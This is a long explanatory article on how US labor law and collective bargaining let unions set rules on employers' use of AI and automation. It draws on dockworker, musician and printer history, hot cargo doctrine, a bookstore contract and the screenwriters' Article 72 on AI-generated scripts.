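# How unions and professions set rules for AI through bargaining and refusal

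## How collective bargaining works and why it reaches AI

Collective bargaining is negotiation between an employer, or a group of employers, and a union that represents the workers. If it succeeds, it produces a collective agreement, a binding contract that sets pay and working conditions for a defined group of workers, called the bargaining unit. These agreements have long determined who does which work, how closely supervisors may watch workers, and what workers receive when their jobs are eliminated. AI affects all of these. For example, a studio can use it to draft a script, and an insurer can use it to answer the phone. Unions have responded by negotiating AI clauses, the terms in a collective agreement that govern the employer's use of AI. Some professional bodies have written their own rules without negotiating with an employer.

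Governance here means rules that bind those who deploy AI. A union contract can qualify, although discussions of AI governance usually focus on statutes, regulators and the safety policies of the companies that build the models. An employer who breaks a contract may end up before an arbitrator with the power to order a remedy, which is stronger enforcement than most voluntary AI codes can offer. How tightly a contract binds depends on its wording and on the labor law behind it.

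### One agreement from start to finish

Suppose an insurer has 600 claims handlers who have no union, and some of them want one. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 (NLRA) governs most private employers in the US, and a federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB, or "the Board"), runs union elections and rules on alleged violations of the Act. If at least 30 percent of the handlers sign union cards, they can ask the Board for an election. If most of those voting choose the union, the Board certifies it to represent all 600, including those who voted against it.

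A union with signed cards from a majority of workers can also ask the employer to recognize it without an election. Barnes & Thornburg's *Top 3 Labor Law Developments to Watch in 2026* explains that for decades an employer could decline and leave the union to seek an election. The National Labor Relations Board made refusal riskier in its 2023 Cemex decision, but Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules Against NLRB’s Cemex Decision and Other Key Labor Developments* (2026) reports that the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that approach in March 2026. An employer that loses an election can also delay bargaining. It cannot appeal the union's certification directly, so it refuses to bargain and waits for the union to file a charge. Franczek's *NLRB Declines to Expand Remedies in Refusal-to-Bargain Cases* (2026) reports a February ruling that such an employer owes workers nothing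 for the raises they might have won in the meantime.

Suppose the insurer does agree to bargain. The union's committee has asked members what they want, and the two sides trade proposals. Both must bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. The employer must bargain over these mandatory subjects if the union asks, and either side may press them until the talks deadlock, which labor lawyers call impasse. The two sides may discuss other lawful topics, but neither may hold up the whole agreement over one. A demand that the insurer tell customers when they are talking to a machine would probably be one of these optional topics, since it concerns the treatment of callers more than that of handlers.

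If talks reach an impasse, the insurer may put its last offer into effect and the union may strike. A strike is risky for both sides. Since a 1938 Supreme Court ruling, employers have been able to hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay and conditions, but not for those who strike over the employer's own violations of the NLRA. More often, the negotiators reach an agreement and the members vote on it. This vote, called ratification, is required by the union's own rules, not by the NLRA. If the members vote no, the committee goes back to bargaining.

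The union usually promises not to strike while the agreement is in force, and in exchange it gets a way to enforce the terms. A handler who thinks the insurer has broken the agreement files a grievance, a formal complaint that goes up through layers of managers and union officers. If they cannot resolve it, the union can take it to arbitration, a hearing before a neutral person chosen by both sides. Courts rarely overturn the ruling. But the arbitrator's job is to interpret the contract, so an arbitrator who thinks an AI system is unwise or unfair cannot stop it unless a term of the agreement covers it.

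### When an employer must bargain over a machine

If the agreement has no such term, the union relies on Section 8(a)(5) of the NLRA, which bars employers from refusing to bargain. It also bars them from changing a mandatory subject of bargaining without first giving the union notice and a chance to bargain.

The duty to bargain is fairly well established for tools that watch or grade workers. Even a speaker on a podcast from Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, says that a unionized company has to bargain over changes such as AI evaluation or monitoring, and that unions use this as a selling point. Whether employers must bargain over replacing workers is a much harder question, and the law on it rests mainly on two Supreme Court cases from before personal computers were common.

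Union members did the maintenance at a Fibreboard Paper Products plant in California until the company dismissed them and gave the work to an outside contractor. In 1964 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the company should have bargained with the union first. The contractor would do the same work in the same plant, so the company's basic operation had not changed. The company expected to save money through fewer workers, reduced benefits and no overtime, all of which a union can make offers about.

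First National Maintenance cleaned nursing homes for a fee. When one home refused to pay more, the company ended the contract and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that the company had no duty to bargain over that decision. The dispute was over the size of the fee, which the union did not control. The justices wrote that an employer must bargain over such decisions only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business.

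The company still had to engage in effects bargaining, which covers the consequences of a management decision when the employer need not bargain over the decision itself. This duty applies even when a business closes. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) describes a ruling that Forepeak Steel was free to lay off its workers and shut down entirely but broke the law by not bargaining over the economic effects on them. The right is real, but by the time the parties discuss severance, the employer has already decided the question the workers cared about most.

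Later rulings distinguished Fibreboard from First National largely by the employer's motive. In Otis Elevator (1984), the Board asked whether the employer had based its decision on labor costs or on a change in the nature or direction of the business. An AI system that does the same work for less money looks much like the contractor in Fibreboard, while one that lets a company sell something new looks more like a change of direction.

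The analogy with Fibreboard helps unions, but it has limits. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result in that case but wrote separately that a firm's choice to "invest in labor-saving machinery" lay outside the duty to bargain. The majority in First National expressly declined to decide how the duty applies to automation. Unions can cite two early Board rulings that required printing companies to bargain before replacing staff with machines, and a later appeals court ruling about cinema projectionists. However, the printing rulings predate First National, and the cinema chain dismissed no one until years after it installed the new projectors, which made it hard to attribute the dismissals to the technology.

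Most AI projects will have mixed motives. An employer may tell investors that an AI system will speed up service while also calculating how much it will save on salaries, and the employer holds the records of both. The National Labor Relations Board has not yet ruled on whether an employer must bargain before replacing workers with AI. SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union, raised the issue in May 2025 when it filed a charge alleging that a video game company, Llama Productions, had replaced union members' work with AI without bargaining.

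### How a union can sign the right away

A union can also give up its right to bargain over a change, sometimes without noticing. Most agreements contain a management-rights clause, which lists things the employer may do on its own. The dispute is over how specific the list has to be for the union to lose that right.

The leading case is the NLRB's *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC* (2024). Endurance, a trash hauler, decided in 2020 to put cameras in its 400 trucks, including the five or six that union members drove out of Florence, Kentucky. The cameras filmed both the driver and the road. When a truck braked hard or changed lanes suddenly, the system saved footage from just before and after, an outside reviewer scored the event, and Endurance decided whether to coach or discipline the driver. The company did not bargain over the cameras, citing a clause in its union agreement that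 let it "implement changes in equipment".

That was enough under the "contract coverage" test, which the Board had adopted in 2019. The employer wins if its action falls within the scope of a clause that allows it to act alone, even if the clause doesn't mention the action. Applying this test, a judge found that trucks are equipment, that cameras change them, and that the union had given up bargaining over both the decision and its effects. The Board reversed the judge and restored its older test, under which a union gives up the right to bargain only by a "clear and unmistakable" waiver, wording that specifically allows the employer to act alone on the matter at hand.

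The older test is still the Board's law, but that may change soon. In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026), Crystal Carey, the Board's General Counsel and chief prosecutor, announced that she would urge the Board to overrule Endurance and bring back contract coverage. In the meantime, she has told regional offices to keep applying existing law. By custom, overturning a precedent takes three votes, and Brightmine's *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions* (2026) notes that Republicans have held three of the four filled seats since August. In September they used those votes for the first time, to drop a set of tests that had protected workers' outbursts, as Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports. *A New NLRB Majority*, from the law firm Taft, lists Endurance among the precedents likely to be overturned in the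 next 12 to 24 months.

The older test was already weaker than it looked, because an employer willing to pay for an appeal had a fair chance of getting the looser one, contract coverage. Zakluiewicz, Devlin and Stanevich, of the employers' law firm Littler, point out that four federal appeals courts apply contract coverage whatever the Board does. One is the D.C. Circuit, where any employer that loses before the Board may appeal. When the NLRB adopted contract coverage in 2019, one reason it gave was that it could not enforce the older test in that court. Endurance has taken its own case there.

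The Board and its General Counsel have offered little guidance on AI itself. The closest thing to it was a 2022 memorandum on electronic monitoring and algorithmic management, which dealt with interference in workers' right to organize, not the duty to bargain. The agency withdrew it on February 14, 2025, according to the NLRB's *General Counsel Memos* page. Carey's list of priorities does not include AI, but it does include a plan to challenge two 2023 rulings that limit an employer's freedom to make changes based on past practice. If she succeeds, a company that has replaced its call software every few years could argue that an AI system is the next replacement.

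### Government employers and teachers

None of this applies directly to public schools, public hospitals or government offices, because the NLRA does not cover government employers. A separate statute governs federal agencies and lets them choose whether to bargain over the "technology, methods, and means of performing work". A federal agency can therefore refuse to bargain over its choice of AI much more easily than a private company can, though it must still bargain over the effects.

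States set their own bargaining rules for state and local employees, and the rules vary widely. North Carolina forbids its public employers to sign collective agreements. Many other states require bargaining over pay and working conditions but reserve education policy for the school board, so unions and boards can argue over whether a tutoring program is a working condition or education policy.

Only about a dozen states allow teachers to strike, usually with conditions. Illinois requires mediation and advance notice. Pennsylvania requires strikers to return in time for pupils to get a full school year. New York bans teacher strikes and docks an extra day's pay for each day a teacher stays out. Connecticut sends deadlocked contract talks to arbitrators, who decide the terms. Teachers sometimes strike illegally, as they did across West Virginia in 2018. Still, a teachers' union that wants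 an AI clause often has to get it through persuasion, public pressure or conceding something else.

### The insurer buys an AI system

The insurer's agreement has two years left when management announces that an AI system will take half of all claims calls from the spring. The union's options depend first on what the agreement contains.

| Wording in the agreement | If the 2024 waiver test applies | If contract coverage applies |
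|---|---|---|
| Nothing on technology or management rights | The insurer must bargain over effects, and over the decision if labor costs drive it | The same |
| The insurer may "implement changes in equipment" | Too general to count as a waiver, so the insurer must bargain as above | The insurer can probably act alone, perhaps on effects too |
| The insurer may automate claims calls without bargaining | The insurer can act alone on the decision | The same |
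| An employee must handle every claims call | The insurer needs the union's consent | The same |

If the agreement has the vague clause about equipment and the 2024 test applies, the union can demand to know how many calls the system will take, what it records, and how many jobs the insurer expects to cut. Endurance also broke the law on this point, by failing to answer when the union asked whether its other sites used cameras. If the insurer's main aim is to shrink the payroll, it must also bargain in good faith to an agreement or an impasse before introducing the system. If its aim is to offer a new round-the-clock service in twelve languages, the union can probably bargain only over the effects, such as severance, retraining, and who takes over calls the system can't handle.

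The union cannot force the insurer to agree, and the Board has no authority to make either side agree to anything, as it stressed in one of the rulings that Faegre Drinker summarizes. After a genuine impasse the insurer may switch the system on, and the union, having promised not to strike, may have to wait two years to apply any real pressure. The Board is also slow. The Endurance union filed its charge in March 2021 and won in December 2024, three years after the agreement had expired. An AI system bought at the start of such a case could be obsolete by the end of it. Delays like this help explain proposals to change the law, such as the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*.

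The last row of the table differs because an employer cannot change the terms of an agreement in force without the union's consent, even if it offers to bargain. The rule covers even changes that benefit workers. In February the NLRB (2026) ruled against GE Appliances for raising some workers' pay above the contract rate without the union's agreement. A clause that keeps a person on every claims call would be difficult to get the insurer to sign, but it would give the handlers something close to a veto until the agreement expires. It would also hold under either waiver test, so the union would have less to fear from a change of majority at the Board.

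Suppose the insurer signs. Three tests help to judge how well the clause works as governance, and they also apply to the real agreements that unions have won. The first is whether the rule changes how the employer deploys AI, or whether the employer promised only what it already planned to do. The second is whose interests the rule serves. A clause that saves 300 handlers' jobs might please callers who want to speak to a human and annoy callers who face long waits, and it does nothing for handlers at a non-union insurer. The third is whether a law could do the same job for more people, and whether it would be passed in time and have anyone to enforce it.

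## Choosing what to demand when a machine can do the work

When a machine can do its members' work, the most direct demand a union can make is a ban, such as a clause that keeps a person on every claims call. The claims handlers could also ask for less. They could allow the AI system on conditions, such as advance notice or human review of its decisions. They could charge the insurer for each call the system takes, or accept the system in return for a promise that nobody loses a job.

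| Demand | What it protects | What it costs the union | How employers get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit the technology | The work itself, for future members as well as current ones | A long fight, and perhaps the employer's business if its rivals automate | Buy from people outside the union, or keep one person nominally involved |
| Attach conditions (notice, consent, human review) | A say in how the machine arrives | Time and expertise, and the machine usually arrives anyway | Call the change minor, or let the review become a formality |
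| Charge for its use | Income for the workers it displaces | The work, and some independence if the union comes to rely on the money | Stockpile beforehand, cap the payments, or switch to something the fee does not cover |
| Accept it in return for job guarantees | The pay of people already employed | The jobs of those who would have come next, and so the union's future size | Wait for people to retire, or pay them to leave |

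Most bargains mix these demands, and a union's demand often changes during the dispute. For example, the US musicians' union started with a ban and ended with a fee.

### Charging for the machine

By 1942 radio stations were playing records in place of live musicians, and bars were replacing bands with jukeboxes. On August 1 the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) stopped making records. The union had about 136,000 members, according to Jacobin's *When Musicians Went on Strike — and Won* (2022). Its president, James Petrillo, had not yet said what would end the recording ban. He admitted this to a Senate committee, according to a bulletin from the broadcasters' association, NAB (1943), which opposed the ban.

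According to AFM Local 802's *The Silence Was Deafening*, Petrillo first offered to negotiate in January 1943. A month later, the union proposed that record companies pay it a fixed royalty, which it would distribute to unemployed musicians. The companies refused to pay into a fund that the union alone would control.

The established record companies could wait because they had recorded as much music as possible before the musicians' recording ban began, as *1942-1944* (2007) describes. Frank Sinatra and other singers also went on recording, with vocal groups in place of bands, according to worldhistory.us. Companies without a backlog were weaker. Capitol, founded in 1942, had to settle before the established labels, according to the University of Oregon's *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes*. Decca signed in September 1943, and smaller firms soon accepted the same deal, a fee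 of between a quarter of a cent and two cents per record. RCA and Columbia held out until November 1944, when competition did much to make them settle. The government was lifting wartime limits on shellac, the material used to make records, and they feared that Decca would flood the market.

More than 600 labels eventually signed, and the fund, which still exists, paid musicians to give free public concerts. But the fee did not bring back the jobs lost to records, and the ban sped up the decline of the big bands that employed many AFM members, because audiences got used to singers. A union that wanted a similar fund for AI would have to set it up differently, with joint or independent trustees, because in 1947 Congress restricted employer payments to funds that a union runs alone.

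The size of the fee matters as much as the principle, because a high enough fee works as a ban. In the 1960s the New York printers' union demanded half the wages the New York Post would save with a typesetting computer. Time's *Unions* reports that the publisher, Dorothy Schiff, called this an "enormous tribute" and got rid of the computer.

East Coast dockworkers got employers to pay for work that containers eliminated. Shipping containers move between trucks and ships without being unpacked, so dockworkers lost much of their job of handling cargo piece by piece. Since 1960, shipping lines have paid a royalty on containers that union members do not pack or unpack. The current contract, published by the employers' group USMX, still sets the 1960 royalty at $1 a ton, with lower rates for some ships. That dollar is worth less after inflation, but the ports also handle far more tons. Labor Notes'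 *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that as volumes rose, employers got a limit on the tonnage and kept half of the royalties above it. The 2025 contract removed the limit. The union takes 10 percent of members' royalties in dues, compared with 0.9 percent of their regular income, so it has its own reasons to want more containers.

### Trading the work for guarantees

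West Coast dockworkers, who belong to a separate union, the ILWU, chose differently. Their leaders had decided they could obstruct new machines for only so long before a showdown they might lose. ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960) reproduces the deal they signed that October. Employers could change working methods and use labor-saving devices, and they no longer had to hire men they did not need. In return, employers financed a $29 million fund, with $1.5 million already set aside and $5 million a year for five and a half years.

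The fund would make up a man's pay if mechanization, but not a slump in trade, cut his hours below an agreed level. It also paid for benefits such as early pensions. The guarantee covered only men who were fully registered at the time, which excluded newer workers and future hires. If the union stopped work in breach of the deal, the employers could cut their payments by up to $13,650 a day.

FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* estimates that the industry saved about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. By that estimate, the fund gave dockworkers about 15 cents of every dollar saved, though they also won wage increases. By August 1969, according to the US Labor Department's *Wage Chronology*, the union was bargaining to have its members pack containers before ships would carry them.

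The employers kept the right to use labor-saving devices, which they had bought in the 1960 agreement. It expired in 1966, but the West Coast employers' association, PMA, quotes very similar wording on these devices from the current contract, in which the two sides also anticipate "fully mechanized and robotic-operated marine terminals". When Labor Notes surveyed US ports in January 2025, it found fully autonomous cranes only on the West Coast.

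New York's newspaper printers won better terms for each member when they looked weaker. Their union, known as Big Six, had shut the city's papers for 114 days in 1962 and 1963. According to Time's *Newspapers*, the strike hastened the Mirror's closure. The union had also defended "bogus", type that members set only for the paper to melt it down, as *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019) describes. In September 1973 its leader, Bertram Powers, sneaked into a trade show disguised as an apprentice, where a salesman told him that the new photocomposing machines could make union printers irrelevant. The following May the union struck the Daily News and, according to History of Information, discovered that the paper could print two million copies a day without its members.

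Powers settled that July. The deal guaranteed jobs for 1,785 people, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. In exchange, the papers could automate as much as they liked. Time's *The Press* reported that members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, and predicted that the contract would "radically shrink" the union. In July 1978, the Times printed its last edition set on Linotype machines, which cast lines of type from hot metal.

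The newspapers presumably paid so much because they still valued a quick and peaceful changeover. The guarantee was also cheaper than it looked, since its cost fell each time a printer retired without a replacement. A lifetime guarantee protects the people who vote on it very well, which helps explain the margin of the vote, but it does nothing to keep the occupation going.

### The East Coast dock dispute of 2024

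The 2018 contract of the East Coast union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), already banned "fully-automated" terminals and equipment, which it defined as involving no human interaction. Steel Market Update (2024) reported that the union suspended talks on a new contract in June 2024 because it had found an automatic gate processing trucks without its members at the port of Mobile, Alabama.

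The gate may not have broken the contract. FreightWaves' *Does the ILA have a point in objecting to automation?* cites sources who said that ILA members checked the gate's work by hand. If they did, the gate was only semi-automated, and the employer could install it with the approval of a joint technology committee. A ban on machines that work without people no longer applies once the employer assigns a person to the machine.

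ILA members struck for three days that October. They went back to work with a 62 percent raise over six years, which would take the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. Automation was still unsettled, with a deadline of January 15. In November the union rejected even semi-automated equipment and broke off talks, according to the Journal of Commerce (2024). The employers argued in USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024) that most ports have no spare land, so they need new technology to move more cargo through their existing space.

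The ILA and port employers reached a deal on January 8, 2025. Fortune (2025) described it as a compromise that gave ports more leeway to modernize but required them to hire workers when they did. Nearly 99 percent of the union members who voted approved it. FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* reports that it covers 24,000 employees at 14 ports and runs until September 30, 2030.

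The contract keeps the ban on terminals and container-handling equipment "devoid of human interaction" and prohibits remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off vessels. For most other new technology, an employer must notify the union in writing before buying it and bargain locally for up to 120 days. If they disagree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter. If the committee fails, an arbitrator makes the final decision. The union can therefore delay such a machine for six months or more and bargain over who will run it, but cannot veto it.

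Enforcement is stricter than in most contracts. The union can demand an audit of any technology that has been through this process. A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund. If the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labor.

The hardest bargaining concerned the cranes that stack containers in the yard. At Bayonne, New Jersey, these move partly by themselves, and one worker watching a video feed can handle several. The new contract allows remote operation but requires at least one operator for each newly installed crane whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. When it is serving only ships, the local parties negotiate the number of operators. Cranes already in use keep their existing staffing. Employers can still buy new cranes, but the rule reduces how much they can save by doing so. Labor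 Notes, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-autonomous cranes to the 116 it has.

### What US law lets a union refuse

Even if a union is strong enough to win a ban, the law may forbid it. In 1959 Congress outlawed most "hot cargo" agreements, in which an employer promises a union not to handle another firm's products. Unions in a dispute with one firm had been using these agreements to put pressure on it through employers who were not involved. The construction and clothing industries have partial exemptions. On its face, a promise not to use prefabricated or AI-made goods is a hot cargo agreement, because the employer stops buying from whoever makes them.

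The Supreme Court's *National Woodwork Manufacturers Association v. National Labor Relations Board* (1967) explains why it may be lawful anyway. Frouge, a building contractor, needed 3,600 doors for a housing project in Philadelphia. Carpenters there had always cut and fitted blank doors on site, which took more than an hour per door. A machine could finish a door in eight minutes. Frouge ordered machined doors, but its agreement with the carpenters' union provided that members would not handle them, and the carpenters refused to hang them. Frouge switched to blank doors, and the door manufacturers filed charges against the union.

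The Court sided with the carpenters because they wanted to keep work they had always done for their own employer and were not targeting the door factories or their workers. The justices called the boycott a shield for the members' jobs and not a sword. But the Board struck down a sentence in the carpenters' agreement that required millwork to carry their union's label. It also ruled against them for refusing machined doors on three other projects, because the owners had specified those doors and the contractors had no power to give the carpenters the work. In 1977 the Supreme Court endorsed the Board's requirement that the employer control the work.

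A union may bargain to preserve work even when technology has made it unnecessary. In *NLRB v. Longshoremen* (1985), the Supreme Court considered rules that reserved for members of the International Longshoremen's Association the packing and unpacking of many containers within 50 miles of a port, even when truckers or warehouse workers would repeat the job. The National Labor Relations Board had objected that a union cannot preserve work that technology has eliminated. The Court replied that unions negotiate these agreements because of such losses, and that the effect on outsiders was irrelevant so long as the union was not targeting them.

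How much work a union can claim also depends on the size of its bargaining unit. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the ILA's right to sue shipping lines for using a new terminal in Charleston where non-union state employees ran the cranes. ILA members had never done that work there, but their unit covers the East and Gulf coasts, so the Board counted loading and unloading anywhere along them as their traditional work, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* (2024).

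### A clause against AI-made material

Suppose a magazine's staff illustrators want a contract clause that bars AI-generated pictures. The Supreme Court has not applied these rules to generative AI, but the cases about doors and containers suggest that the clause is probably lawful if the illustrators have always drawn the magazine's pictures and the magazine chooses its own art. The illustrators would not have to show that they are as fast as the software, and it would not matter that an AI company lost a customer.

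A clause that banned one AI company's pictures because the company fights unions would probably be an illegal hot cargo agreement. The illustrators would also have trouble claiming the magazine's animated videos if they had never made any, because the work must be "fairly claimable" by the employees in the unit, according to the NLRB's *"Hot Cargo" agreements (Section 8(e))*. If an advertising agency's client insists on AI-made images, the agency is like the contractors whose clients had specified machined doors, and a strike against it by its artists over those images would probably be unlawful.

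It is safer for a union to name the work its members will keep ("staff illustrators will draw every cover") than to name products the employer must refuse. *Securing Workers' Futures*, an article in the American University Law Review, proposes strengthening the union's position by treating replacement with AI as a form of subcontracting, like the subcontracting in the Fibreboard case. Employers would then have to bargain over it, and a union could strike for a clause protecting its members' work once its contract had expired.

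Other laws may still conflict with a union's demands. After the Supreme Court approved the ILA's container rules, the Federal Maritime Commission found that shipping lines broke the Shipping Acts by carrying out those rules, according to the Department of Justice (1988). Freelancers have less freedom to bargain than employees because antitrust law limits what they can agree on among themselves.

### Seven booksellers in Washington

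A union can get an AI clause without closing the ports. UFCW Local 400's *Solid State Books Workers Ratify New Contract* (2026) announced a three-year agreement, ratified on July 13, that covers seven people at an independent bookstore in Washington, DC. The national union's bargaining department supplied the AI wording, which is far shorter than the Hollywood unions' terms on scripts and digital replicas.

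UFCW's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (2026) summarizes the clause as letting AI enhance the booksellers' work but not replace them. The sentence it quotes is narrower and provides only that nobody in the unit may lose a job, rank or regular hours "as a result of" the shop's use of AI. This is a job guarantee like the printers', except that it lasts three years and the union did not have to accept any particular machine to get it. An employer with no plans to automate gives up little by making such a promise, so it is easier to win early.

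The quoted sentence protects the booksellers but not their tasks, so the shop could let software choose the stock or recommend books. Nor does it require the shop to replace someone who quits, although the contract's higher minimum staffing may. If the owner installs an AI system and then cuts hours, citing poor sales, the union would have to show that AI was the real cause. Under the clause, the shop may also use video surveillance for "a variety of mission support purposes" if it respects employees' privacy. If the shop later installs cameras that use AI to track staff, it could argue that the booksellers have already agreed to them.

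## Writing rules for AI-generated scripts

The AI clause that Hollywood's screenwriters won in 2023 is about three pages long, compared with the booksellers' single sentence, and much of it covers pay and credit. The clause is Article 72 of the screenwriters' collective agreement, the Minimum Basic Agreement. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), negotiates the agreement with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major US studios and streaming companies. The agreement sets the lowest fees a company may pay for film and television writing, and writers in demand negotiate higher fees.

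### The 2023 strike

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about five months before the screenwriters' previous agreement expired. Writers' pay was already falling, and according to the union's magazine, Written By, studios were looking for ways to pile more work onto fewer writers. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, looked like another way to do that. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that many writers feared it would make their profession obsolete.

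In a comparison of demands and results, the WGA (2023) listed three rules it had proposed for AI. Under the proposal, AI could not write or rewrite "literary material" (the agreement's term for the scripts, outlines and other writing it covers), AI text could not serve as source material, and companies could not use members' scripts to train AI. The AMPTP rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings about advances in technology.

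The strike began on May 2, 2023, and the two sides reached a tentative agreement on September 24, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. The union valued the whole deal at $233 million a year, compared with $86 million for the studios' offer before the strike and $429 million for its own proposals. The studios moved from offering meetings on AI to accepting binding terms, but the union did not win the bans it had asked for.

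| Union's demand in May 2023 | Final text in September 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI can't write or rewrite literary material | AI is not a writer and its text is not literary material, but companies may still generate text |
| AI text can't be source material | Unpublished AI text that a company gives a writer does not count as source material for credit |
| No training on members' scripts | Each side keeps whatever legal rights it has |

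Like the musicians in 1942, the writers started with a ban and later settled for payment. The fee the musicians won went into a fund for free concerts, whereas Article 72 raises the fee of the writer who does the job.

### What Article 72 requires

The article first defines generative AI ("GAI") as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content, and lists ChatGPT and Midjourney among its examples (WGA, 2023). The definition excludes "traditional AI", such as the software behind visual effects and programs that perform "operational and analytical functions".

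The companies then agree that neither kind of AI is a person, so neither can be a writer, and nothing either one writes is literary material. This protects writers' pay. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains that revision pays much less than original writing. If a chatbot's screenplay counted as literary material, the first human to work on it would only be revising it.

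Under the article, a company that gives a writer unpublished AI text and tells the writer to base a script on it must disclose that AI produced the text. The company cannot treat the text as assigned material, which would lower the writer's fee, or as source material (such as a novel), which would affect the writer's credit. The text cannot disqualify the writer from "separated rights", which the originator of a story can keep even though the studio owns the script. These rights include payments for sequels. The company also promises not to publish AI text in order to evade these rules.

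Writers may use AI themselves if the company consents and they follow its policies on issues such as privacy and copyright. A script written this way still counts as literary material. The company cannot require writers to write with a program like ChatGPT as a condition of employment, though it can require them to use one that does not generate text, such as a plagiarism checker. The terms favor the company, which can stop a writer from using AI, while a writer who dislikes the company's AI draft can only turn down the job or insist on disclosure and the full fee.

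The two sides agreed to leave their dispute over AI training unresolved, and each reserved its legal rights. The agreement gives the example of a writer who has kept certain rights in a script and may argue that they cover its use to train AI. Each company must also meet the union at least twice a year, if the union asks, to discuss the company's current and planned uses of generative AI. These talks may be confidential, but the union keeps its right under the NLRA to seek information it needs to enforce the article.

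### What an AI-generated screenplay costs a studio

Suppose a studio generates a complete screenplay with a chatbot and asks a writer to rewrite it. The film will cost at least $5 million, which makes it "high budget" under the WGA Basic Agreement. The minimum fee for rewriting a screenplay is $46,152 until May 1, 2027, according to the AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026).

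Article 72 doesn't allow that fee. The studio owes the $103,822 minimum for a screenplay, plus $23,077 because the writer is treated as having had no material to work from. The total, $126,899, is the same as the minimum for an original screenplay in the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026). The same reasoning applies to lower-budget films and to television, although the gap is smaller.

| Job | Minimum if the AI text counted as a writer's work | Minimum under Article 72 | Difference |
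|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite an AI screenplay, film costing $5 million or more | $46,152 | $126,899 | $80,747 |
| Rewrite an AI screenplay, cheaper film | $30,273 | $61,990 | $31,717 |
| Write a one-hour network prime-time script from an AI story | $31,225 | $47,460 | $16,235 |

If the studio could pay the rewrite fee, it would save more than these differences, because employers also contribute 27.75 percent of writers' earnings to pension, health and parental benefit funds. With those contributions, the gap on the high-budget film is about $103,000. The fee can also affect whether a writer qualifies for the union's health plan. In May 2026 that required $46,759 in covered earnings, about $600 more than the minimum fee for a single rewrite.

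A writer who starts from a blank page also gets $126,899, so the chatbot's draft saves the studio nothing on the minimum fee. The studio might still generate a draft because it hopes for a faster or better script, but it cannot use the draft to pay the writer the lower rewriting fee. Nobody has to judge how good the draft was or how much of it the writer kept. If the studio later hires a second writer to revise the first writer's version, the second writer gets the ordinary $46,152 for rewriting a human's script.

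Credit also earns writers money. When a cinema film goes to television or streaming, its credited writers share 1.2 percent of the distributor's gross receipts, or $120,000 on receipts of $10 million. That is almost as much as the original fee. A studio cannot reduce the first writer's claim to credit by citing the AI draft. A union committee settles disputed credits, and companies must accept its decisions. The union therefore has more control over credit than over fees, which it has to pursue through a grievance and then arbitration.

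### What Article 72 leaves open

The pay and credit rules apply only once a company gives AI text to a writer. Before that, an executive can generate a hundred story ideas and full drafts of the best five without telling anyone. If the executive then describes the winning idea to a writer aloud, the studio could argue that it supplied no "written material". Article 72 also does not forbid a company from filming an AI screenplay without hiring a writer. Copyright law discourages that more than the contract does, since US courts have held that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted.

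A studio could also buy AI text that someone else has published. The special rules cover only unpublished text, and although the companies promised not to publish AI text to get around them, that promise doesn't bind anyone else. If someone outside the companies self-publishes an AI-written novel and a studio buys the film rights, the novel could count as source material like any other book.

The article mostly does not cover story analysis. A studio can use software to summarize the scripts that agents submit, score them or predict ticket sales. It is less clear whether the article covers AI-written notes on a draft. The WGA tells members on its web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a company must disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer. But the contract requires disclosure only for text that the writer must use as the basis for a script, and a studio could argue that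 notes do not meet that description. The union handles some new uses of AI through advice, such as telling members to refuse AI transcription of their pitch meetings, which it compares to leaving written material behind for free.

Shrinking staffs may threaten television writers more than AI screenplays do, because companies pay many writers by the week. At current minimums, a staff writer with a 20-week guarantee earns $103,280, and one with a 14-week guarantee earns $78,358. If studios come to expect teams that use AI to finish sooner, they can offer shorter jobs without giving writers any AI-generated text.

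Article 72 does not address this, but the union won separate staffing rules in the same strike. Once a company has ordered a season, it must hire at least three writers for up to six episodes, five for seven to twelve, and six for thirteen or more. The union had asked for seven writers on an eight-episode season, and the agreement requires five. The minimums do not apply if the company hires one writer for all the episodes, an arrangement that AI could make more practical.

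### Whether the writers won

Reaction to the 2023 deal was mostly favorable. The Los Angeles Times' *What's really inside the Hollywood writers' deal?* counted the AI terms among the writers' hard-fought victories. Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology, told Fortune (2023) that he hoped the terms would be a model for other industries that create content.

*AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), from the labor-relations consultancy LRI Online, questioned whether the result was really a union achievement and argued that the wording protected the studios as much as the writers. This argument has some merit. The studios had their own reason to keep human writers because they wanted scripts they could copyright, and Article 72 lets them reject any use of AI that might weaken their rights. The union also dropped its demand for a ban on AI writing and postponed the question of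 training.

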